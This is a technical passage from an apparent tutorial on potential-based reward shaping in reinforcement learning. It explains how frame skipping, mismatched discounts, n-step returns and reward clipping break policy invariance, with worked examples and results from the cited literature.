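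In a hierarchy like this one, the guarantee doesn't extend to how each manoeuvre is carried out. The planner learns those inner choices too, but scores them only by the rewards up to the manoeuvre's end. Over that span the shaping terms add up to γ^kΦ(s_{t+k}) − Φ(s_t). The first term depends on where the manoeuvre finishes, so it acts as a real reward for finishing in a promising position. This may help, since the inner score otherwise leaves out everything that follows, but it can also change which inner choices score best.

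### Frame skipping

With frame skipping, an agent repeats each action for several frames before choosing again. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) report in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* that the original deep-learning agent for Atari games repeated each action for four frames, and that later work went up to 180 in some games. They treat a skip like a k-step option, discounting the rewards inside it and applying γ^k to the value at the next decision. They prove that a fixed policy then has the same value at every skip length, so correct shaping lowers that value by Φ(s) whatever the skip length.

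Code often adds up the rewards of the skipped frames without discounting them and applies γ once per decision. This is compatible with shaping if the shaping wrapper sits outside the skipping wrapper. The shaping wrapper then receives only the states in which the agent decides, and γΦ(s_{t+4}) − Φ(s_t) is the correct term because γ is the discount per decision.

Trouble starts when the order of the two wrappers is reversed. The program then computes a shaping term for each frame and sums the four of them:

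(γΦ_1 − Φ_0) + (γΦ_2 − Φ_1) + (γΦ_3 − Φ_2) + (γΦ_4 − Φ_3)

= γΦ_4 − Φ_0 − (1 − γ)(Φ_1 + Φ_2 + Φ_3).

The learner should receive only γΦ_4 − Φ_0. The rest is an error equal to (γ − 1) times the sum of the three intermediate potentials. If they are all 10 and γ is 0.99, the error is −0.01 × 30 = −0.3 per decision. For an agent that remains at that potential indefinitely, the discounted errors sum to −30, or three times the potential.

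The error is this large because the two discounts imply different horizons. A discount of 0.99 per frame gives a horizon of about 100 frames, while the learner's 0.99 per decision gives one of about 100 decisions, or 400 frames. The shaping discount is therefore too small for the learner, which is more dangerous than being too large. For a skip of k frames, the total error is k − 1 times the potential, so a skip of 180 frames would make it 179 times the potential.

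The size of the error depends on how the learner discounts between decisions. If it applies γ^4 between decisions but does not discount the rewards inside the skip, the error in the same example is only −0.006 per decision, because no frame's shaping term is off by more than 3%.

*Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) averages the rewards collected during a skip instead of summing them. With a fixed skip length, the average is the sum divided by a constant, so per-frame shaping would cause the same error relative to the task reward as it does with summing. If the length varied during training, even the potentials at the decision points would not cancel. For example, the agent would receive γΦ/4 for arriving in a state after a four-frame skip but lose only Φ/8 for leaving it on an eight-frame skip.

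Moving the shaping wrapper outside the frame skip fixes all of these cases, as long as the shaping discount equals the learner's discount per decision. A program that has to shape every frame can instead use the k-th root of the learner's discount, where k is the number of frames per decision (0.9975 for four frames and a discount of 0.99). It needs this root both inside each shaping term and to discount the shaping terms within the skip.

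### n-step returns and advantage estimation

Many algorithms add up several real rewards before using a value estimate. They don't need the k-step formula for this if the program has already shaped each step correctly. An n-step return is the discounted sum of n rewards plus γ^n times the estimated value of the state reached. The n shaping terms add γ^nΦ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t) to this return. The learned value of the last state is V − Φ instead of V, which cancels the γ^nΦ(s_{t+n}) term. The result is the unshaped n-step return minus Φ(s_t), for every n.

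Some replay buffers can still introduce an error because they merge n steps into a single stored transition. Code that adds shaping after the merge must discount the next state's potential by γ^n, because the one-step formula leaves the same residual as it does for a long action.

Generalised advantage estimation, which PPO uses to judge actions, brings in a further factor, λ. It starts from the one-step errors

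δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

each of which measures how much better a step turned out than the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, had predicted. It then adds them up with weights (γλ)^l. These weights don't match the γ inside F, so one might expect λ to spoil the cancellation. But the potentials cancel inside each δ, before any weighting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that when the critic has learned V − Φ, every shaped δ equals the unshaped one. This requires zero potential at terminal states, correct treatment of time limits and a reward that nobody has normalised.

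Before the critic has learned this, λ does make a difference. With a critic that still outputs zero everywhere, the shaping terms contribute

−Φ(s_t) + (1 − λ)[γΦ(s_{t+1}) + γ²λΦ(s_{t+2}) + …].

At λ = 0.95, each later potential keeps a small weight. This is part of the early guidance that shaping provides, and it fades as the critic learns. Replacing γ with γλ in F would create a permanent mismatch.

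The shaping has to be added before the algorithm computes its value estimates and their targets. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's progress scores as potentials and adds the shaping term F before the training library Stable-Baselines3 collects the rewards, so the estimates and targets contain the same shaping. The paper's training runs had shaping switched off because querying the model at every step took too long, so they provide no evidence on how this arrangement performs.

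### Scores that depend on episode length

So far the learner has received a wrong reward. A correct reward can also mislead the people who read the logs, because training logs usually show the plain sum of an episode's rewards. Without discount weights, the shaping terms of an episode add up to

ΣF = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s_1) + Φ(s_2) + … + Φ(s_T)].

The bracket has one term per step, so the score depends on how long the episode lasted. A negative potential raises the score of longer episodes, and a positive one lowers it.

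Both signs occurred in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments. In the maze without lava, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned when the agent could see only a 5 × 5 patch of squares. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time scored between 2.51 and 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal scored between 2.11 and 2.14. If such an agent had begun to succeed, its learning curve would have gone down. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average score would have meant keeping one that rarely reached the goal.

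Adding 1 to the potential then reversed the sign. In the runs that learned, the undiscounted sum of the shaping terms was −0.61 to −0.85 for a timeout and −0.10 to −0.16 for a success. Two of ten runs still failed, so the bias in this sum does not by itself explain why agents got stuck. PPO maximises a discounted return, where this bias nearly disappears.

With a positive potential, an agent that crashes can get a higher plain score than one that completes the task. Suppose the potential averages 10 during an episode and γ is 0.99, so each non-terminal step lowers the score by 0.1 on average. One agent completes the task in 200 steps and earns a task reward of 10. Another crashes after 20 steps and earns nothing. Excluding the −Φ(s_0) term they share, the successful agent scores 10 − 19.9 = −9.9 and the crashed agent scores −1.9.

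A search over discounts is especially prone to this problem because the shaped score depends on 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, as in the earlier maze example, an agent that spends 324 steps at its starting distance gains 3.24 from the bracket. It would gain 32.4 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.32 at γ = 0.999. Ranking the settings by shaped score would therefore favour the most short-sighted agent for a reason unrelated to the task. The same problem affects comparisons between potentials of different sizes and between shaped and unshaped runs.

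The fix is to select by the task reward alone. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did so by switching shaping off during evaluation. The wrapper in *rm_environment.py* instead returns the task reward in the usual place and the shaped reward in a separate field, `rs-reward`, so an ordinary logger records the task score while the learner uses the shaped reward. If an old log contains only shaped rewards, adding Φ(s_0) to their discounted sum gives the discounted task return for any episode that ended in a terminal state.

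### Methods that maximise the plain sum

Some methods optimize the plain sum of rewards directly. An evolutionary algorithm scores many candidate policies by their total reward and builds the next generation from the best. It applies no discount, so it needs γ_S = 1. Copying 0.99 from a PPO configuration would add the length-dependent bracket to every candidate's fitness, and the algorithm would then select for long or short episodes.

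Correct shaping does not help an algorithm that compares candidates only by their total reward. If terminal states have potential zero, the shaping terms add the same amount, −Φ(s_0), to every candidate's total from a given start. The algorithm does not use the step-by-step guidance that makes shaping useful to other learners. If the code keeps the ordinary potential when time runs out, candidates get credit for ending in a promising state. This can help the search, but it changes the ranking of candidates and therefore breaks policy invariance.

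Learners that maximise the average reward per step also need γ_S = 1, though shaping can still help them. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) gives an example with two states, where staying in the better one earns α − β more per step than staying in the other. An attempt to switch states succeeds only with a small probability ε and earns the same immediate reward as staying. A potential of (α − β)/(2ε) on the better state raises the expected immediate reward for trying to reach it by (α − β)/2. With γ_S = 1, the shaping terms add up to the last potential minus the first, so their average per step goes to zero over a long run.

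With 0.99 in the formula, shaping would instead subtract 1% of the better state's potential, or 0.005(α − β)/ε, from the reward for each step there. When ε is below 0.005, this penalty exceeds the better state's advantage, so the agent does better by staying in the worse one.

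## Leaving the discount out on purpose

Some programmers know that their learner discounts future rewards but still leave γ out of the shaping term because the correct term can look wrong. It sometimes gives a negative reward for a step forward or a positive one for a step back.

### Why the correct formula can look wrong

If the potential is positive, standing still earns a shaping reward of γΦ(s) − Φ(s), a penalty of (1 − γ)Φ(s) per step. A step forward earns a positive shaping reward only if Φ(s′) is larger than Φ(s)/γ. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from potential 100 to 100.5 earns 0.99 × 100.5 − 100 = −0.505, and it would have to reach about 101.01 for a shaping reward of zero. If the potential is negative, standing still earns a positive shaping reward, which is the opposite problem.

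| Move | Correct term, from Φ = 100 | Correct term, from Φ = −100 | Without γ, from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward by 0.5 | −0.505 | 1.495 | 0.5 |
| Stay | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Back by 0.5 | −1.495 | 0.505 | −0.5 |

The forward step is the best move in every column and beats staying by nearly the same amount (0.495 or 0.5), so an agent that has tried all three moves many times will rank them correctly. The sign of the potential matters earlier in training, when the agent compares a move it has tried with moves it hasn't, whose Q-values are still at their starting value, usually zero. With a positive potential, each move's Q-value drops below zero when the agent tries it, so the agent goes on to try all the others, which is thorough but slow. With a negative potential, the first move's Q-value rises above zero, and the agent may keep repeating that move even if it was a step back.

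### Experiments on chains and mazes

Grześ and Kudenko (2009) studied how the discount and the sign of the potential affect learning in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, Grześ's 2010 doctoral thesis, contains a longer analysis. Grześ assumes that the potentials of neighbouring states differ by 1. If the potential is positive, forward steps earn negative shaping rewards close to the goal, where the potential is highest, once it exceeds γ/(1 − γ). This threshold is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. With a negative potential, steps away from the goal earn positive shaping rewards when the agent is more than γ/(1 − γ) steps from it.

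He tested this with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, on a chain of states that the agent had to walk from end to end. Each step gave a reward of −1, and γ was 0.95. On a chain of 32 states, the agent learned faster with the negative potential than with the positive one. On 40 states, the negative potential worked very well for about 200 episodes, but then the episodes grew long again. On longer chains, the agent with the negative potential never settled on a good policy.

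The shaped Q-values, Q − Φ, explain the failure. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, no policy has a task return below −20. At 39 steps from the goal the potential is −39, so every action there has a shaped value of at least −20 + 39 = 19. The Q-table starts at 0, so whatever the agent tries first looks better than anything it hasn't tried, and it can walk in loops far from the goal. Grześ found that starting the table at a higher value, such as 100, prevented the loops.

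Both kinds of potential did worse with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The negative potential kept the agent from reaching the goal in a reasonable time on chains of 32 states or more. On a chain of 128 states, the agent with the positive potential did better than the unshaped learner early on but later fell well behind it.

Grześ also tried a partial repair, setting the shaping reward to 0 whenever the agent stayed in the same state. This didn't fix the negative potential, and it made the positive one worse. Bumping into a wall now gave a shaping reward of 0 while other moves still had negative values, so the agent learned to bump into walls.

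His other proposal was to drop γ and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The positive and negative potentials then performed equally well, and both learned the 128-state chain. His two potentials differ only by a constant, and he kept the goal's ordinary potential instead of setting it to zero, so the constant cancelled on every step and the results had to match. On a 25 × 25 maze with a fairly accurate potential, dropping γ also made both versions learn faster than the unshaped agent.

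Grześ proved that leaving out the discount can change the optimal policy, but he accepted the risk. He argued that an agent may never find the optimal policy in a large task anyway, so a good policy learned quickly can be worth more. That argument is reasonable, but two of his supporting points are weaker. He says the effect on the policy is small when γ is close to 1, but the worst case for an agent that can linger doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1. He also says the plain difference in potential is robust against loops because its terms add up to zero around any loop. That is true of an undiscounted sum, but a learner with γ = 0.9 earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 by going from potential 5 to 8 and back.

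The plain difference failed on Grześ's third test, a textbook maze with each square split into 64, where reducing the straight-line distance to the goal leads into a dead end. With a penalty per step, the agent never reached the goal. With a goal reward, it learned for a few hundred episodes and then got stuck in the dead end. Grześ blames the dead end and the misleading potential, but the missing discount may have contributed. Suppose leaving a dead end takes k steps that each lower the potential by 1, and each later step raises it by 1. Without γ in the shaping term, the agent is penalized for the first k steps and rewarded only afterward, when discounting makes the rewards count for less. At γ_L = 0.95, leaving lowers the agent's return if k is 14 or more, under either of his task rewards. Staying in the dead end is then optimal under the faulty reward, so further training wouldn't help.

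### The humanoid robot

Jeon and colleagues cite the 2009 paper as their reason for setting γ_S to 1. They found that the correct term could make learning unstable, and that training converged "far more stably and quickly" without the discount. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. They also say that other studies of potential-based shaping don't report changing the discount, although doing so made a significant difference in their work.

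They simulated the MIT Humanoid with its arms fixed and ten leg joints under the agent's control. The task was to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. They trained the robot with PPO at a discount of 0.99, using 4,096 simulated copies at once. They compared three reward functions, with ten runs each. The first contained only the baseline rewards, such as rewards for following the command and penalties for falling and jerky movement. The second added direct rewards for an upright body, a height near 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. The third used the same three quantities as potentials.

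All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations, or about half an hour. The potentials gave a slightly higher baseline return and slightly faster learning, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. Runs with potentials were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline alone. Robots trained on the baseline rewards alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait.

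The clearest benefit was easier tuning. Jeon and colleagues added one shaping reward at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the direct rewards had large weights, the robot ran worse in order to satisfy them. The reward for an upright body hurt running the most, since a running body naturally leans and sways. The potentials worked well over a much wider range of weights.

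These potentials were ordinary direct rewards put through the difference formula, so without the discount, the robot receives the correct shaping term plus 0.01 times the same direct reward at each step. The experiment therefore compared direct rewards with correct shaping plus 1% of those rewards.

| Shaping reward | Direct weight | Residual weight | Residual as a share of direct |
|---|---|---|---|
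| Upright body | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Height | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Leg joints | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

The residual was probably too small to matter here. Even at ten times its tuned value, its weight is 0.1, no more than the smallest weight on any direct reward in the comparison. The robots' heights also suggest that the residual was weak, because a strong one would have pulled the robots trained with potentials towards the target of 0.60 metres. They ran at an average height of 0.639 metres, while those trained with the direct rewards averaged 0.596 metres.

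Plain differences average close to zero over a long run for any policy, good or bad. Jeon and colleagues also observed that the shaping rewards stayed centred on zero during training, but took this as support for the theory of policy invariance.

It is also unclear why the correct term caused trouble. The robot chooses an action every hundredth of a second, and its posture changes little in that time, so subtracting 1% of the potential at each step may well have reversed the sign of many shaping terms. But the reward for following the command would still have been far larger. Jeon and colleagues published no learning curves for the correct term, so we don't know how large the instability was.

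Later work has used the potentials more than it has examined the discount. A review, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), lists the approach of Jeon and colleagues among the ways to make reward tuning easier. *MAPL* (2026) learns rewards for walking robots from preferences over several objectives and adds potential differences to speed up training. The potential differences helped MAPL beat all its rivals on four locomotion tasks, but they often made training stall or become unstable when added to two of the rival methods. The paper suggests that poorly structured rewards in those methods may be the cause. It compares training with and without potential differences, so it doesn't test the effect of γ.

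*EvIL* (2024), an imitation-learning method, also uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but with better justification. It defines the return as an undiscounted sum over a fixed-length episode, and on the last step it uses the starting state as the next state. The shaping terms then sum to exactly zero for every policy. However, the residual reappears if the training algorithm uses a discount.

### LunarLander, where the difference belongs to the task

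In LunarLander, a popular practice task, an agent has to land a small spacecraft on a pad. The source file *lunar_lander.py* computes this potential:

Φ = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 for each leg on the ground.

The reward for a step is the new potential minus the old one, without a discount, minus a fuel penalty. The penalty is 0.30 for a frame of the main engine at full power and 0.03 for a frame of a side engine. On the last step, the code replaces the whole reward with +100 if the lander has come to rest, or −100 if it has crashed or left the screen.

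The lander starts 1.41 units above the pad, in the scaled units of the agent's observations, so its potential is about −141 before counting any speed or tilt. For a learner that discounts, the residual is 1 − γ_L times the potential:

| Lander's state | Potential | Residual per step, γ_L = 0.99 | Residual per step, γ_L = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, at starting height | −141 | −1.41 | −0.14 |
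| Still, halfway down | −70 | −0.70 | −0.07 |
| At rest on the pad | +20 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

At the starting height with γ_L = 0.99, the residual is almost five times the penalty for firing the main engine, so the agent has a stronger incentive to come down quickly than to save fuel. With γ_L = 0.999, the residual is about half that penalty.

Whether leaving out the discount is a bug depends on what counts as the task reward. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation includes the change in potential in the reward and scores an episode by the undiscounted sum, with 200 points counting as a solution. The correct shaping discount for an undiscounted sum is 1. A clean landing on the pad earns about 161 points from the potential and 100 for coming to rest, and loses about 30 for fuel, for a total of roughly 230. The page lists several known bugs, but the missing discount is not among them.

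The potential also defines part of the goal. The lander gets +100 for coming to rest, whether on or off the pad. Because the code overwrites the last step's reward, it never subtracts the final potential, so a lander that comes to rest half a unit from the pad scores 50 points less than one that rests on it. Nothing else in the reward favours the pad. A programmer who added γ and a terminal potential of zero to fix the code would remove that preference, and the task would become landing anywhere using little fuel.

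Overwriting the last step's reward also keeps the agent from rushing to end the episode. If the terminal potential were zero, a lander that left the screen at its starting height would collect about 173 points of shaping reward, more than the 100-point penalty for leaving.

Adding γ and changing nothing else would make hovering score higher than landing. With γ = 0.99, hovering at the starting height would earn 1.41 per step, or about 700 points in 500 steps. Subtracting at most 150 for fuel leaves more than twice the score of a good landing.

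Researchers can still choose a narrower definition of the task. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* splits the same reward into four parts: the result of the landing, a "shaping reward" and penalties for using each of the two kinds of engine. If only the landing and the fuel count as the task, the shaping reward has no guarantee of policy invariance, because the discount is missing and the last step is overwritten.

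### Ways to keep the guarantee

Programmers can change the signs of the shaping rewards without giving up policy invariance. One way is to shift the potential by b/(γ − 1), as Müller and Kudenko recommend, which adds b to each shaping reward except the last. In the first example, b = 1 lowers the potential of 100 to 0. A step forward then earns 0.495, staying earns 0 and a step back earns −0.495. But one constant can't fix the signs everywhere. If the potentials originally ran from 0 to 100, the shift lowers the smallest to −100, and standing still there earns 1 per step. Similarly, adding 1 to the negative potential that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used turned a bonus for standing still into a penalty.

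If all Q-values start at Q_0, the first update raises a Q-value when the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_0. Müller and Kudenko therefore choose the shift b = (1 − γ)Q_0 − r, where r is the task reward for an ordinary step. The starting values matter even when the potential is the optimal value function. With that potential in a 25 × 25 grid, Q-learning converged quickly when the Q-values started at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or at 1.

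They tested the rule in the same kind of grid with γ = 0.95, three starting values and several shifts, averaging five runs for each combination. With a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting values. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift was again the only one that helped, but some runs converged very quickly and others not at all.

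The failures come from the last step. With r = −1 and Q_0 = 0, the rule gives b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. The agent gets those 20 points back when the episode ends, even by timeout, so some agents kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out.

They then used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced. Shifts of zero or below made learning faster than without shaping, while positive shifts left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 per step until an underpowered car gets up a hill, and the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved this task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. The best policies came from b = 1, the value the rule predicts for Q-values near zero.

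A shift might also have worked for the humanoid. Its potentials add up to at most 6, so subtracting 6 from the total in every non-terminal state would bring an upright robot's potential close to zero and remove almost all of the penalty for holding a good posture. The robot would get back at most 6 points by falling, much less than the 100-point penalty for the fall. Jeon and colleagues don't report trying this.

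Changing the shape of the potential can correct the sign of the shaping reward across the potential's whole range. When the potential is positive, the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward grows with the potential. If each step of progress multiplies the potential by a constant factor greater than 1/γ, every forward step earns a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko raised 32 to the power of a progress score between 0 and 1. In their grid, the goal is 48 steps from the start, so each step multiplies the potential by about 1.075, which is above the 1.053 needed at γ = 0.95.

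Rescaling does less, because multiplying a potential by a positive number changes the size of each shaping term relative to the task reward but not its sign. On a 16-state chain with a penalty for each step, tripling the positive potential let Grześ match the results of the negative one. In his maze with the dead end, though, multiplying the shaping reward by 50 made the early episodes very long, and multiplying it by 10,000 kept the agent from reaching the goal in a reasonable time. Müller and Kudenko show that the goal reward also limits the scale. If the task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and the Q-values start at zero, the potential just before the goal has to stay below 1, or the step into the goal earns a negative shaped reward.

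Raising the learner's discount and the shaping discount together shrinks the problem. At γ = 0.999, the step from 100 to 100.5 earns 0.40 instead of −0.505, and staying earns −0.1 instead of −1. But the longer horizon usually makes the learner's estimates noisier and learning slower. It can also change which policy is optimal for the task reward, so raising the discount suits tasks where the designers wanted the longer horizon anyway.

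The mismatch can also be temporary. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) keeps the task's discount in the shaping term but starts training with a smaller one, so that the agent follows the potential more closely while it explores. The learner's discount then rises gradually to the task's value, which removes the residual and restores the guarantee.

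## Clipping the reward after shaping has been added

Clipping the reward can spoil the shaping term even when the program computes that term with the right discount. It forces every reward into a fixed range, usually −1 to 1, so a reward of 7 becomes 1 and a reward of −3 becomes −1. Rewards inside the range don't change. Potentials cancel only if the learner receives every gain and every later loss at full size, and clipping shrinks the large ones.

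### Why Atari agents clip rewards

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained DQN on seven Atari games with the same settings. Scores differ widely between games, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too high for another. During training they therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This limited the size of the learner's errors and made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones, and they evaluated it on the real game scores.

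The loss of information matters more in some games than in others. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping makes knocking down one pin as good as knocking down ten. In Pitfall, penalties as small as −1 are common, while rewards of 2,000 to 5,000 are rare. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that clipping made this game nearly impossible to learn because it gave far too much weight to avoiding penalties, and that multiplying the rewards by 0.001 instead solved the problem. But clipping can also make a game easier. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) found that agents did worse on some games with unclipped rewards.

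That paper proposed Pop-Art, which leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the values that the network learns to predict. Later agents mostly compressed those values with a nonlinear function. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this compression had become the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, and Agent57, the leading agent of the time, used it. For PPO, *DNA* (2022) found no advantage in clipping the reward over normalising it.

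Clipping is still common. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, lists it as on by default in the Atari wrappers of Gymnasium, Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1. A programmer who adds shaping inside an Atari environment and then applies a standard wrapper may therefore clip the shaped reward without writing any code to do so.

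### How clipping breaks the cancellation

Suppose a robot stacks three blocks, and the potential is the number of blocks in the tower. Once the tower is complete, the robot can press a button that ends the episode with a reward of 1, or it can knock the tower over and start again. No other step has a task reward, and γ is 0.99. One lap of building and knocking over gives:

| Step | Weight | Shaping term | After clipping to [−1, 1] |
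|---|---|---|---|
| First block, 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Second block, 1 to 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Third block, 2 to 3 | 0.9801 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Tower falls, 3 to 0 | 0.9703 | −3 | −1 |
| Discounted sum | | 0 | 1.94 |

The robot gains potential in three small steps that fit inside the clipping range and loses it in one large step that exceeds the range. Clipping removes two thirds of the penalty for the large step, so each lap earns 1.94. If the robot repeats the lap forever, its discounted total is about 49.

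Building the tower once and pressing the button earns much less. Placing the three blocks earns 2.91, and clipping raises the last step's reward from 1 − 3 = −2 to −1, so the discounted total is 1.94. With correct shaping, this plan would earn 0.97 and endless laps would earn nothing.

Raising the reward for the button doesn't solve the problem. With a reward of 100, the last step is worth 97 before clipping and 1 after, about the same as placing one block. The whole plan then earns 3.88, and a larger reward can't raise that total. Clipping at 1 therefore distorts the task because it understates large losses of potential and shrinks large task rewards to the size of a shaping term.

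The distortion changes sign if the potential rises in one jump and falls in small steps. Visiting the same potentials in the opposite order, from 0 straight to 3 and then down one at a time, yields −1.94 per lap after clipping. An agent might then avoid a useful action, such as opening a door to the next room, because it receives only part of the reward for the rise in potential but the full penalty when the potential falls.

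Clipping can remove even a small shaping term. If the agent scores a point and gains 0.5 of potential in the same step, the reward of 1.5 is clipped to 1, the same as for the point alone. If the agent later loses that potential without scoring, the learner receives the full penalty. In a game where the agent scores often, this could leave the learner with a net penalty for moving towards a promising state.

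### The repayment on the last step

The reward on the last step of an episode is often the most likely to be clipped. When terminal potentials are zero, the shaping term on that step is −Φ(s). Grześ says this step "neutralises" the potential accumulated earlier. If the potential is positive and grew gradually, this term is usually the episode's largest shaping term in magnitude.

Suppose the robot has finished its tower and can press the button, fall into a pit that ends the episode with no reward, or wait forever:

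| Choice | Task return | Correct shaping | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Fall into the pit | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Wait forever | 0 | −3 | −3 |

After clipping, success and failure give the learner the same reward, because both fall below the lower limit. The agent still has a reason to end the episode, but no reason to prefer success. Adding a penalty of 1 or even 100 for falling into the pit would make no difference, because clipping would remove it too.

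With a negative potential, shaping adds a reward on the last step instead of a penalty, and clipping reduces that step's total reward. Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Under correct shaping, walking to the goal earns a discounted total of 10.91, while standing still forever earns 10. The shaping reward for each step forward falls from 1.09 at the start to 1 on the last step, which also earns the goal reward of 1. Clipping limits the total reward on each step to 1, so the walk earns only 9.56. Standing still earns 0.1 per step, which clipping doesn't change, so its total remains 10 and it becomes the better choice. The goal reward no longer appears in the learner's data because shaping alone already brings the last step's reward to the limit.

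Clipping does no harm if the shaped reward always stays inside the range, as it does, for example, when the potential lies between 0 and 1 and the only task reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The shaped reward on the last step is then between 0 and 1 at the goal and between −1 and 0 anywhere else. With an added penalty of 1 for failure, the shaped reward would no longer always stay inside the range, because the reward on the failing step would be −1 minus the potential.

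### Bonuses that ignore every loss

The extreme case is a bonus that rewards gains in potential and ignores losses altogether:

max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)).

With this bonus, the agent loses no reward when the tower falls. A lap earns 2.97, and repeating laps forever earns about 75. The bonus that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles had the same defect.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's general formula, the undiscounted sum of a one-sided bonus around any closed loop is half the total movement of the potential, up and down. This is because the potential rises by exactly as much as it falls, and the bonus rewards only the rises. Any loop on which the potential changes therefore gives the agent a positive total bonus, which it can collect again by repeating the loop.

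The 20 agents they trained with such a bonus ran in loops, and none learned its maze. When these agents always took the action they rated highest, they revisited a state in every episode on one of the two mazes and in 99.7% of episodes on the other. In episodes that ran out of time, the undiscounted bonus totaled between 11.0 and 11.5, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for the correct shaping term. Both used the same potential, which was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal divided by the starting distance.

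Those sums suggest that the agents found a better strategy than stepping back and forth between two squares. That loop earns at most 0.118 and takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around twice. A 324-step episode fits 54 such loops, which would earn at most about 6.4 in total. The agents probably ran longer laps, which need fewer turns per square travelled.

Looping also lowered the agents' death rate, so someone who tracked only that measure might have mistaken the faulty bonus for an improvement. In the maze with lava, 7.7% of their early training episodes ended in the lava, compared with 22.5% for agents without shaping.

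The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clipping at ±1, because the bonus also omits γ and has no upper limit, in addition to ignoring losses. The potentials were also so small that clipping the correct shaped reward at ±1 would have changed almost nothing except the reward for the step into the goal, which would have changed by less than 0.1. But the missing discount is unlikely to explain the loops. With these negative potentials, restoring γ while still ignoring losses would have rewarded the agents slightly more for each step forward and given them some reward for standing still.

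Some robot software has a similar option, such as `only_positive_rewards`, which LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* page lists as on by default. If a program applies such a floor to the total reward, the damage to the shaping depends on the robot's other rewards. A robot that earns 10 per step for following commands and loses 3 in potential still has a total of 7, so the learner receives the full penalty. If the robot earned nothing else on that step, the total would be raised from -3 to 0 and the learner would receive no penalty.

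### Other non-linear maps

Compressing rewards with a smooth curve breaks the cancellation for the same reason as clipping them at a hard limit. Three gains of about 1 no longer balance a loss of 3 if the curve shrinks the loss by a larger proportion than the gains.

Four alternatives appear in reinforcement learning code. The sign function returns −1, 0 or 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, bends smoothly towards −1 and 1. *IMPALA* (2018), a system for training agents on many machines at once, describes an "optimistic" version that multiplies the positive part of tanh by 5 and the negative part by 0.3. The symmetric logarithm, or symlog, turns x into ln(|x| + 1) and keeps the original sign, so it has no upper or lower limit. Applied to the shaped reward in the tower example, they give:

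| Map | One lap | Laps forever | Laps forever, potentials divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip to [−1, 1] | 1.94 | 49 | 0 |
| Sign | 2.00 | 51 | 51 |
| tanh | 1.27 | 32 | 0.19 |
| IMPALA's version | 10.89 | 276 | 35 |
| Symlog | 0.68 | 17 | 0.59 |

Using smaller potentials completely removes the distortion from hard clipping and almost removes it for tanh and symlog, which are nearly linear around zero. It doesn't help with the sign function, which turns a reward of 0.001 into 1. It only partly helps with IMPALA's clipping, which weights gains almost 17 times as heavily as losses, however small they are.

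The sign function also magnifies the small terms that correct shaping gives an agent for standing still. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −0.5, it raises the reward for standing still from 0.005 to 1 per step, and the discounted total from 0.5 to 100. With a positive potential, the agent receives −1 for each step it stands still, and also for any step forward so small that its shaping term is negative.

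The literature uses "clipping" for both the sign function and ordinary clipping. Mnih and colleagues called their sign function clipping, while Castro describes the Atari practice as clipping to [−1, 1]. The two give identical results on unshaped Atari scores, which change by whole numbers, but very different results once a program adds fractional shaping terms, so it is worth reading the wrapper's code to see which one it applies.

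### Compressing the values instead

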